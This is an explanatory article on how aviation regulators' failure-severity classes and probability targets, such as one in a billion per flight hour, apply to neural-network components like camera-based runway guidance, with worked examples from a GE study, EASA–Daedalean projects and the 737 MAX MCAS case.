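# Aviation severity classes and failure-probability targets applied to machine-learned components

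## How aircraft certification turns severity into probability

Aviation regulators judge the systems of a large passenger aircraft, such as its flight controls and electrical power, on two linked scales. One grades the effect of a failure in five severity classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic. The other sets how often regulators will tolerate an effect of each class, down to about one occurrence per billion flight hours for catastrophic effects. Engineers developed the scheme from the 1960s onwards for equipment that breaks, wears out or loses power, and whose failure rates they can learn from service records. Software never fitted the scheme well, and neural networks, which developers now propose for jobs such as finding a runway in a camera image, fit it even less well because their behaviour is learned from training data, not written down in advance. Whether a manufacturer could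 state a one-in-a-billion target for such a network, and then show that the network meets it, depends a good deal on what the number means for ordinary equipment.

### The rule and the circular

In the United States, the governing text is 14 CFR 25.1309, which applies to transport-category aeroplanes, roughly airliners and larger business jets. Its current wording comes from *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in August 2024. Paragraph (b) requires that each catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure, that each hazardous one be extremely remote, and that each major one be remote. Apart from a limit of 1/1000 on certain hidden failures, the paragraph contains no numbers.

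The numbers come from the FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which followed three days later. The circular describes one acceptable way of showing compliance but is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another. One in a billion is therefore guidance on how to interpret the legally binding phrase "extremely improbable".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own version of the rule, CS 25.1309, and its own guidance. The FAA harmonized its 2024 rule with the European text as far as it could, and the five classes and their probabilities now match. Small differences remain. For example, the FAA exempts jammed flight controls from all of paragraph (b) because, in its view, assigning a numerical probability to a jam is impractical, whereas EASA exempts them only from the ban on single failures. The latest version of EASA's *CS-25 Large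 Aeroplanes* that the agency lists is Amendment 28, from December 2023. EASA's *ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023), which adopted that amendment, also updated the guidance on how rigorously manufacturers should develop complex systems.

### Five grades of effect

The FAA uses "failure" to mean any occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, whether it stops working or does the wrong thing. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft, and on the people in or near it, that one or more failures cause or contribute to, given the phase of flight and the weather. The FAA assigns severity to the failure condition rather than to the part.

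Early in a design, manufacturers list the possible failure conditions by going through every function and asking what would happen if the aircraft lost it or if it malfunctioned. This is called a functional hazard assessment. How the equipment works inside matters little at this stage. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push a landing aircraft into the ground. Its software may be complex, but its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Engineers should likewise be able to list the ways a neural network's output could be wrong and ask what each would do to the aircraft, even if the network's workings are obscure.

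A failure condition with no safety effect causes inconvenience at most, as when the in-flight entertainment stops working. A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work, and may cause passengers some physical discomfort. Failures of transponders (which identify the aircraft to air traffic control), position lights and public address systems may be no worse than minor, even though regulations require aircraft to carry this equipment.

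A major condition significantly reduces safety margins, significantly increases the crew's workload, or causes physical distress and possibly injuries in the cabin. The FAA asks manufacturers to classify the loss of a system's failure warning as major in its own right, unless they can show otherwise, because the crew is less able to cope with a failure without the warning.

A failure condition is hazardous if it greatly reduces safety margins, leaves the pilots so overloaded or distressed that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely, or causes serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew. An attitude display that shows a badly wrong pitch or bank angle without warning belongs at about this level. In its guidance for *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA generally treats an error above 5° in pitch or 10° in roll as dangerous,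 and expects such an error without warning to be extremely remote, which is the probability that goes with the hazardous class. A wrong output that nothing in the system flags is called an undetected erroneous output. It is often worse than a blank screen, because pilots who see a blank screen look elsewhere.

A catastrophic condition would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A thrust reverser, which directs engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft on the runway, can cause one if it opens in flight. Under the 2024 rule, the manufacturer must either show that the aircraft can still fly and land safely with the thrust reversed, or assume that it cannot and meet the requirements for a catastrophic condition.

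The boundaries between the severity classes are conventions, and regulators have disagreed about them. During the 2024 rulemaking, Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, told the FAA that any failure condition that causes a death should be classed as catastrophic. The FAA declined, citing its long-standing practice, industry standards and consistency with European rules.

### The probability terms

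Each severity class above the lowest has a probability term defined in words, and the circular adds a numerical range to each definition.

| Severity class | Permitted probability | Meaning in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No requirement | – | No requirement |
| Minor | Probable | Expected one or more times in the life of each aircraft | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, but above the order of 10⁻⁵ |
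| Major | Remote | Not expected in the life of each aircraft, but possible several times across a number of aircraft of the type | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less, but above the order of 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | Not expected in the life of each aircraft, but possible a few times across all aircraft of the type | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less, but above the order of 10⁻⁹ |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | Not expected at all in the total life of all aircraft of the type | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

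A probability below the range always passes, so the lower ends only separate the terms. For minor conditions, the FAA requires no calculation and accepts ordinary industry practice. Because the limits are stated as "on the order of", a calculated probability may also exceed them by a factor of two for a remote condition and by a factor of three for an extremely remote or extremely improbable one, so 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still count as extremely improbable. The FAA allows this because engineers seldom know component failure rates precisely enough for a more exact limit.

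### Where one in a billion comes from

The last figure in the table goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, as the FAA tells it in a historical appendix, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It also estimated, roughly, that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Later European guidance, JAA's *System Design and Analysis* (the Joint Aviation Authorities were the body that preceded EASA in this work), gives the same reasoning and adds the premise that new designs should do no worse than the record. The arithmetic has two steps:

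- 10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 1/10 from systems = 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together;
- 10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 catastrophic failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

Concorde's own standard capped the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions at 10⁻⁷ but set no limit for any single condition. Nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets such a cap until someone has analysed every system numerically and added up the results. So when the British authority carried the standard over into its general airworthiness requirements, it assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of the total. The JAA wrote that it had picked the hundred "arbitrarily". Such a share is a failure budget, the part of the total tolerable probability that goes to one system or component. Engineers divide it further as they work down from the aircraft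 to its parts.

The derivation does not adjust the figure for the number of catastrophic conditions that a particular aircraft has, so a design with three hundred of them, all at the limit, would have three times the original total. It does not adjust for fleet size either. If a thousand aircraft of one type fly 60,000 hours each, the fleet flies 6 × 10⁷ hours in all, and a condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur 0.06 times on average over the fleet's life. That agrees with the words "not expected at all". With ten thousand aircraft the average rises to 0.6, and the chance of at least one occurrence is close to even. The condition then meets the number but not the words, and the manufacturer has to satisfy the words. The FAA does not present the values as accident-rate goals or as expectations. It has kept them since Concorde because it judges that the safety aircraft have achieved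 in service under the whole method, numbers and design rules together, remains acceptable.

### What "per flight hour" means

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times manufacturers predict a failure condition will occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, engineers calculate the probability of the condition on a typical flight of mean duration and divide it by that duration. If the probability changes from one flight to the next, they average it over a long run of flights before dividing.

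For a single part that the crew or the system has checked at the start of the flight, the calculation is simple. If the part fails at a rate λ₁ during a first phase of length T₁, λ₂ during a second phase of length T₂, and so on, then

P(failure on the flight) = 1 − exp(−(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + … + λₙTₙ)),

which for small rates is very nearly the sum in the inner brackets. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours has a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of failing on a flight of two and a half hours. If the aircraft carries two such parts, and only the failure of both is catastrophic, the probability per flight is the square of that, 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The pair meets the target with room to spare, though neither part comes within a factor of a thousand of it. This is how manufacturers reach 10⁻⁹ at all. They do not observe it, since watching a system for long enough to see such a rare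 failure is hopeless in practice; they measure commonplace failure rates and multiply them, and the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent.

A hidden failure, such as a backup that has silently stopped working, can last for many flights, so its probability grows with the time between checks. One line of the FAA's worked example combines an active failure that has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour on a 2.5-hour flight with a hidden failure that has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and may go undiscovered for 1,000 hours. The two probabilities are 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻³, and their product is 10⁻⁹. The design still does not comply, because the hidden failure exceeds the rule's 1/1000 limit, which applies however unlikely the active failure is.

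When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, paragraph 7.6 of the circular does not let the manufacturer average its probability over the whole flight. The failure condition has to meet the criterion in that phase, as a probability per flight, which the engineer converts to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, however long the flight. For example, if an aircraft uses a function only to land, on flights that last five hours, averaging would turn a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing into 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would pass. Under paragraph 7.6, the limit is instead 10⁻⁹ per landing. The same rule would apply to any vision system that works only during taxi, take-off or approach.

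Similar rules apply to the weather probabilities used in the calculation. For conditions that the aircraft is designed to meet, such as flight in cloud or landing in very low visibility, the FAA expects a probability of 1. For others it publishes accepted values, such as 10⁻² per flight for a crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing (a later Dutch study estimated 3 × 10⁻³). An engineer may multiply such a value by the probability of a system failure only if the weather and the failure are independent or the analysis accounts for the link. They are not independent if, for example, a camera-based function tends to go wrong in fog.

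### No single failure, however rare

The second half of the requirement for catastrophic conditions does not involve probability. The designer must assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during any one flight, and the result must not be catastrophic. This applies even to a valve with a proven failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour. The rule, known to engineers as fail-safe design, is older than the numerical targets and still takes precedence over them. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) lists the usual techniques, including redundancy, physical separation of systems and built-in quality, and the agency considers any one of them alone seldom adequate.

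The FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, so three hydraulic pumps that one leak could disable count as one failure. A common cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent elements at once, can come from a fire, a burst rotor, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Two computers that run the same faulty program will make the same mistake at the same moment, so the second does not protect against it. The same is true of two copies of one neural network, and may be true of two different networks trained on the same images.

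There are few exceptions. A manufacturer may exclude a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply will not happen, but the FAA forbids using probabilistic methods to make that case. The JAA also observed that service experience without a given failure, however extensive, "can never be enough".

When the FAA drafted a companion rule on how system failures affect the aircraft's structure, Bombardier, Airbus and Transport Canada were among those who wanted to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing sided with the FAA. The FAA kept these failures in the rule, saying that it had never accepted a single failure as extremely improbable and that excluding them would reduce safety. EASA's version of the rule does not explicitly mention single failures.

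### What the numbers leave out

The FAA intends its figures solely for evaluating "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. The circular does not formally define the term, but the phrase seems to refer to failures whose rate engineers can estimate from data and keep low through design and maintenance, such as those of pumps, relays and circuit boards. The figures do not cover human error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the mistakes of flight crews or mechanics.

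For catastrophic failure conditions, a calculation alone is generally insufficient because its inputs and methods are uncertain. The manufacturer must justify the assumptions, data and technique, and even a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. When a system is new and data to validate the analysis are lacking, the FAA expects either extra conservatism in the analysis or design, or a demonstration that the conclusion does not depend on the uncertain values. A learned component, whose behaviour developers fit to data, would initially fall into this category.

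### Why software has levels and no failure rate

Software has been an exception to these probability calculations for decades. A program does not wear out. Any error in it is present in every copy from the first day and shows whenever the inputs and internal state trigger it. For that reason the FAA distinguishes errors from failures, so a design mistake may cause a failure but does not count as one. To give a program a failure rate, an engineer would need to know which errors remain in it and how often flights will trigger them. The JAA judged it infeasible to assess even the number or kinds of errors left after development and test.

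Engineers can test simple equipment exhaustively and so characterise its behaviour completely. The FAA recognises that exhaustive testing of complex or highly integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests. For these systems it accepts development assurance instead, which is planned, documented work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. How much of this work developers must do depends on how severely the system could affect the aircraft.

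The accepted guide for whole aircraft and systems is ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International. For software it is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA, published in Europe as ED-12C. Under these documents, the functional hazard assessment determines the assurance level. The levels run from A, for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic condition, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, for software with no safety effect. Higher levels require more evidence, and more of it must come from people other than the developers. Written requirements run from the system down to low-level requirements from which a programmer can write code directly, and reviewers trace each requirement to the code and each piece of code back to a requirement. The tests are based on the requirements, and the developers then measure how much of the code the tests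 exercise. At level C the tests must execute every statement. Level B also requires them to produce every outcome of every decision, and level A also requires them to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety analysts may not use the levels as though it did. Level A and 10⁻⁹ both appear in the catastrophic column because that severity requires level A for the software and 10⁻⁹ for the hardware it runs on. No formula converts a software level into a failure probability. The belief that level A software is good enough for a function whose failure would be catastrophic rests on engineering judgement and on the service record of aircraft that fly with it.

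### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable constants called weights, of which there may be thousands or many millions. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The last layer gives the answer, perhaps a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that another aircraft is in view. We can write the network as f(x; w), where x is the image and w is all the weights.

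Developers do not choose the weights by hand. They collect examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, and define a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers depart from the correct ones. Over n examples the loss is

L(w) = (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on one example. Training starts from random weights. A computer works out in which direction a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats this a great many times, usually on a small batch of examples at each step. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step. For use in an aircraft the natural course is to stop there and freeze the weights, after which the network is an ordinary, repeatable calculation.

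Developers test the network on examples kept out of training, because a network can do very well on pictures it has already seen and badly on new ones. Twelve wrong answers on 10,000 held-out images give an error rate of 0.12 per cent for images like those the developers collected.

The program that carries out these multiplications is short, and a team could develop it to level A. But the network's behaviour is determined by its weights, and the methods of DO-178C are hard to apply to them. A developer can write the requirement "report any aircraft within two kilometres", but cannot break it down into statements about pixels from which a programmer could write code, which is why a network is used. The training examples take the place of detailed requirements, and no single weight can be traced to any one example. Measuring coverage is of little use, because almost any image exercises nearly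 every instruction. An engineer who finds a wrong answer has no faulty line to correct and usually adds examples and trains the network again, which can change every weight and may make previously correct answers wrong. Regulators have only begun to write guidance for such components.

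## A worked example: a neural network that steers an aircraft on the runway

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by GE engineers, applies the usual hazard assessment to a neural network in a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the work as research and published it in July 2026, but the study does not represent FAA policy. The group had earlier worked on a learned component whose failure would have only minor effects and wanted a harder case, so it assumed level A "for the purpose of research". The study mainly aimed to improve a safety argument built on three general properties of a product, but it also shows how far the usual hazard assessment can be applied to a neural network.

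### Three cameras, three networks

The aircraft carries a camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, made up of an input filter and a trained network. The filter is meant to block images unlike those in the training data. The network computes two numbers from each image that passes: the crosstrack position d, the sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading angle θ between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. The flight management system, a computer that today mainly handles navigation, receives all three pairs of numbers, decides on a correction and sends it to the autopilot. The system has two versions, only one of which lets a human, the pilot, override the autopilot.

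### The hazard assessment

Paul and colleagues considered two ways each function could fail. The system might stop providing it, or might provide it incorrectly, whether or not the error was detected. For the whole system, this gives two failure conditions, loss of steering and incorrect steering. They classed both as catastrophic, which calls for level A, because either could prevent a safe landing. Within the system, they gave the same class to the loss of data from all three perception units and to "hazardously misleading" data from the three combined.

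For most equipment, such as the attitude display, engineers expect an undetected erroneous output to be worse than a loss. The study does not distinguish between the two. That is reasonable if no pilot is present, since nothing else can steer. With a pilot on board, an announced loss ought to be less severe than an unnoticed wrong command, because the pilot can take over. Paul and colleagues nevertheless treat a failure as potentially catastrophic in both versions.

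In CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities agreed on minimum severity classes for failures that make an aircraft leave the runway. Veering off the side at more than 60 knots is catastrophic, between 30 and 60 knots at least hazardous, and at 30 knots or less at least major. They add that speed alone should not determine the class. In the GE study, the landing phase lasts until the aircraft stops or turns off the runway, so "catastrophic" fits the fast part of the roll but may be stricter than necessary for the slow part. For the fast part, the target under the FAA's circular would be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per landing.

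At the level of the network, the study lists two failures:

- In a robustness failure, the image contains some common disturbance that the training data lacked, such as noise, tilt or stretching, and the network computes a wrong position or heading.
- In an out-of-distribution failure, the nature of the input has changed, for example because a mechanic has replaced or recalibrated the camera. The filter rejects the image and the network produces no output.

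The first can lead to incorrect steering and the second to loss of steering. Paul and colleagues call these failure conditions too, although in the FAA's usage they are only causes of one. The researchers also recognise a cause that neither entry covers, which is that a network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image simply because that image was not in its training data. They regard this as "acceptable" behaviour for a learned component, since no network is right every time, but they still count it as a failure because its effect on the aircraft could be the same.

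The filter cannot help in that last case, because the image is ordinary. The study's requirements do little to prevent it either. One requires the training data to include every *known* variation of the input that can affect the output, except attacks. This constrains the data but not the network's behaviour, and Paul and colleagues set aside the question of how good a requirement it is.

### The data and the errors

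The images came from a public data set that Stanford researchers had made for earlier work on taxiing. They had recorded one frame per second in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 while a simulated Cessna 208B, a small propeller aircraft, moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport. The camera was on the right wing, so the data set contains no views from the nose or the left wing, where the GE design places two of its three cameras.

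The network's designers kept it small so that a verification program could analyse it. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted each picture to greyscale and reduced it to 8 × 16 pixels. Each pixel is the average of the brightest points in its part of the picture. The layers have 128, 16, 8 and 8 units, followed by two outputs. If the first layer only holds the 128 pixel values, as its size suggests, the network has about 2,300 weights and biases.

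They trained one network on each of four lighting conditions and a fifth on all of them together. The fifth, which the GE study uses, had 179,327 images for training and 26,396 for testing. The table gives each network's squared error, averaged over the test images and combined for the two outputs.

| Trained on | Tested on morning | Tested on afternoon | Tested on overcast | Tested on night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
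| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained only on morning images had an error about 45 times larger at night than in the morning. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers use to assess a model and the data it receives in use. Training on all four conditions removed most of the problem, and the combined network did better at night than the one trained only on night images. Its error at night was still four to six times its error in the other conditions. All these tests used the same simulated runway, so they do not measure how the network would do on another runway, on a wet or snow-covered one, or with a real camera.

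### Why the average error is not a failure probability

A failure probability requires a definition of failure, such as a position error of more than ten metres. The study sets no such limit. It requires the perception unit and the network only to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline, without specifying how accurately, and does not require either to compute the crosstrack position.

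Even with a limit, the average squared error would not show how often the network exceeds it. Suppose the average squared position error is 4 m². One network could produce this by being exactly two metres off on every image, and it would never break a ten-metre limit. Another could be exactly right on 99 images in a hundred and 20 metres off on the last, since 0.01 × 20² is also 4. It would break the limit on one image in a hundred. The most that the average alone supports is an upper bound, known as Chebyshev's inequality:

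P(error ≥ t) ≤ (average squared error) / t².

If the average squared error is 4 m² and the limit t is ten metres, the bound is 4 per cent. Lowering it to 10⁻⁹ per image would require an average squared error of 10⁻⁷ m², or a typical error of about a third of a millimetre. No camera-based system will be nearly that accurate. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but finding it would require information about the rare large errors, which can't be recovered from an average.

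The figures in the table are even harder to interpret because they combine errors in position with errors in heading. If they simply add squared errors in metres and degrees, the night figure of 15.7 could mean a typical position error of four metres with a perfect heading, or a typical heading error of four degrees with a perfect position. They are also errors per image, while the safety target applies to a whole landing, during which the network processes many similar images.

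Paul and colleagues carry the severity analysis down to the network, but they state no failure probability for the network, the perception units or the complete system, and they allocate no failure budget. Their hazard assessment implies a quantitative objective, because the catastrophic class comes with one. In their conclusion, they leave open the question of how to quantify failure probabilities for learned models the way engineers do for ordinary sensors.

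### When the networks disagree, and when they agree

A single network cannot recognise its own mistake on an ordinary image, so Paul and colleagues make the flight management system responsible for detecting such mistakes. It must announce a failure when the values from all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They offer this as a simple illustration, and it leaves much undefined as a requirement.

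It does not define how large a difference counts as disagreement, or how long a cycle lasts. An aircraft rolling at 100 knots and pointing three degrees away from the centreline moves about 2.7 metres sideways every second, so it would cross half the width of a 45-metre runway in a little over eight seconds. If a cycle took one second, the interval at which the simulator images were recorded, the announcement would come after ten seconds, which is too late. At twenty cycles per second, it would come after half a second.

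The requirement also applies only when all three inputs disagree. If two networks agree on a wrong position and the third is right, the system announces nothing, and it will steer by the wrong value if it follows the majority. The study does not specify a voting rule. Suppose the system uses a majority vote, the networks err independently, and each is dangerously wrong on one landing in a thousand. At least two would then be wrong on about three landings in a million, which is thousands of times the target for a catastrophic condition, although they would not always be wrong in the same direction.

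It is doubtful that the three networks fail independently. Their cameras view the same runway at the same moment, in the same light. If the networks share training data, a bright strip of snow or an old painted line that causes an error in one could well cause the same error in all three. Their outputs would then agree, and the monitor would not raise an alert. The FAA would count their errors as a single failure unless the manufacturer had evidence that the networks do not fail together, and the study provides none.

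Announcing an error turns an undetected erroneous output into a known loss of the steering function, which Paul and colleagues also class as catastrophic. The input filter has the same effect when it rejects an image. Both measures improve safety only if something else can take over, such as a pilot or a backup that does not depend on the cameras. With a pilot on board, a manufacturer might be tempted to argue that incorrect steering is not catastrophic, because the pilot would correct it.

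### How a classification can be wrong

Boeing made an argument of this kind for the 737 MAX. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had no machine-learned component. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated too large an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilot countered the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

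Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not, up to the limit of its authority. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, Boeing classed this as major for normal flight. It assumed that pilots would notice the movement, counter the forces on the controls immediately and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. The classification mattered because a major condition need only be remote and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. In its later review of the aircraft, the FAA identified MCAS's use of a single angle-of-attack sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser as safety issues.

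Boeing had tested the classification with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. They did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS. Such a fault also shakes the pilot's control column to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The crews of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 faced all of this at once. The left sensor read about 20° higher than the right one on the first flight and about 59° higher on the second. The Lion Air crew countered more than twenty nose-down movements before losing control. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still out of trim and hard to hold level. MCAS acted once more after they apparently switched the trim back on.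 The two accidents killed 346 people. Another Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's flight before 610 and landed safely after some trial and error with the switches. The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard assessment as the design of MCAS changed. The panel also noted that certification of a modified aircraft concentrates on the changes and what they affect. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, although MCAS now depended on them. In 2020 the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* described fragmented oversight of MCAS and reported that Boeing had rejected the idea of an indicator light for it.

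Congress responded by instructing the FAA to put more emphasis on how manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA did so in its 2024 circular. A manufacturer that relies on crew action must now verify that the system gives the indications, that pilots will recognise them, and that pilots can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. It should also examine what happens if they act late or not at all, and it may not use crew action as a substitute for sound design. The FAA still allows a manufacturer to assume a correct response if the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, and its guidance on crew action sets no standard response time.

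A manufacturer who counted on the pilot would have to show that the pilot can notice the wrong steering and correct it within the few seconds before the wheels reach the runway's edge. If all three networks agreed on the wrong position, the pilot would have to notice and correct the error without an alert.

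## The view that a network's error rate can be measured and budgeted

Aircraft designers already work with imperfect instruments. A radio altimeter makes small errors in height, its maker measures their size and frequency, and the designer of an automatic landing system allows for them. Paul and colleagues left open how to do the same for a neural network, but Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, had already worked out an answer with EASA. In their method, developers run the network on many representative inputs, count its errors, and enter the error rate in the safety analysis as they would for a sensor.

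The two developed the argument in two joint projects, each of which ended in a report called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway as its example. EASA called the result a first major step towards "learning assurance", meaning development assurance adapted to components that learn from data. It has since included the landing system as a use case in its guidance paper on machine learning. At a symposium in November 2020, EASA said that traditional safety assessment methods are compatible with neural networks, "with some adaptations" (EASA 2020). The second project, which ended in May 2021, dealt with a system that detects other aircraft.

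### The network as a sensor

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues write the correct answer for an input x as f(x) and the network's answer as f̂(x), so that

f(x) = f̂(x) + e(x),

where e(x) is a measurement error like that of any other sensor. They then choose a score m for how bad an error is, and aim for a guarantee of the form

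average of m in service < average of m measured in development + ε,

where ε is an allowance for unseen inputs, which theorems called generalization bounds supply and which shrinks as the data set grows.

If m is 1 whenever the error exceeds a stated limit and 0 otherwise, its average is the fraction of inputs on which the network fails, and a safety analyst can use that as a probability. Squared error would not work as m, for the reason shown in the GE example.

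The guarantee holds only if the developers draw their test data independently from the mix of conditions the aircraft will meet, and if the network that flies is the one they tested. The second condition is easy to meet. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) describes an industry project with members from Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, which concluded that the first learned components in commercial aviation would learn only during development. A network that kept learning in service could have a new error rate after every update.

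Cima and colleagues want guarantees for the network instead of relying on a separate safety monitor because, to notice a missed aircraft, a monitor would have to find that aircraft itself, which is the same difficult task. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, and if they were frequent, the function still would not work. They therefore want a high assurance level for the network together with its tracking software and its check for unfamiliar inputs, and they would not let a manufacturer lower that level by adding an outside monitor.

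### Whether a fixed network can have a failure rate

A frozen network is deterministic. At a panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace described this as "same input, same output every time." Engineers usually count this as a virtue, but it invites the objection that a network that misreads an image will misread it every time, so its mistakes are design errors, like those in ordinary software, rather than random failures.

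The reply is that chance enters through the inputs. Nobody knows in advance which runway, light, haze and angle of approach the camera will meet on a given flight. Let E be the set of images on which the network's error exceeds the limit. The failure probability is then

p = P(x ∈ E),

the chance that an image x from service falls in E. Nothing in the network is random, yet p is a definite number, and developers can estimate it from a random sample of images without knowing what else E contains.

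An error rate can be defined the same way for ordinary software, but engineers do not use one there, largely for a practical reason. Good flight software has so few errors that random testing finds none, and a test without failures gives only an upper limit on the error rate. Networks fail far more often. If a network is wrong on about one image in a hundred, 10,000 independent test images will show around a hundred errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. The case for measuring error rates is therefore strong at the rates networks typically have on single images, but it weakens as the required rate falls towards one in a billion.

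It also makes p depend on both the network and its surroundings. If an operator starts flying to different airports, or more often at dusk, p changes even though the network's weights stay the same. Errors are also spread unevenly across the fleet. A network that mistakes a traffic cone for a helicopter, an example in Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, will probably make the same mistake on the next pass. A road that resembles a runway could mislead every aircraft that approaches the same airport in similar light, so an accurate fleet-wide average can hide an airport where the system nearly always fails. Cima and colleagues ask developers to remove such systematic errors by improving the training data or, if that fails, to identify the conditions in which they occur and deal with those separately.

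### Two camera systems

The traffic detector in the second EASA project looks for aircraft that carry no transponder, which existing collision-warning equipment cannot find. A network processes one picture at a time and marks each possible aircraft with a box, a category and a confidence value. Ordinary software then joins the boxes from successive pictures into tracks. Cima and colleagues chose this design to keep the part that is hard to guarantee as small as possible.

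Between September 2020 and September 2021, Daedalean and the FAA tried the approach on a prototype of the landing system. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system works. A forward-facing camera takes six pictures a second. One network finds runways in the picture, and a tracker follows them. A second network takes a 128 × 128 pixel crop around the selected runway and computes six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the position of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if extended. Ordinary software looks up the runway's width in a database, converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation, and smooths the result over time. The system is meant for small aircraft in daylight and good visibility, from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before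 the runway.

Balduzzi and colleagues graded the failure conditions both for guidance shown to a pilot on a display and for guidance that steers a fully autonomous aircraft.

| Failure condition | Guidance for a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of guidance, announced | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of guidance, unannounced | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, announced | Minor | Minor |
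| Wrong guidance, unannounced | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of the system's self-monitoring | Major | Catastrophic |
| Assurance level for the guidance function | C | A |

The network makes the same errors in both uses. On the scale for transport aircraft, however, the tolerable rate of unannounced wrong guidance would drop from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per hour once the pilot is gone. (The FAA accepts higher rates for small aircraft.)

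Balduzzi and colleagues offer the autonomous column only as an example. In it, they gave runway detection just level D because they considered loss of the function but not detection of the wrong thing. Undetected wrong guidance is catastrophic without a pilot, and their own fault tree for the piloted use (a diagram of how causes combine into a failure condition) lists locking on to the wrong runway, or to something that is not a runway, as a cause of wrong guidance.

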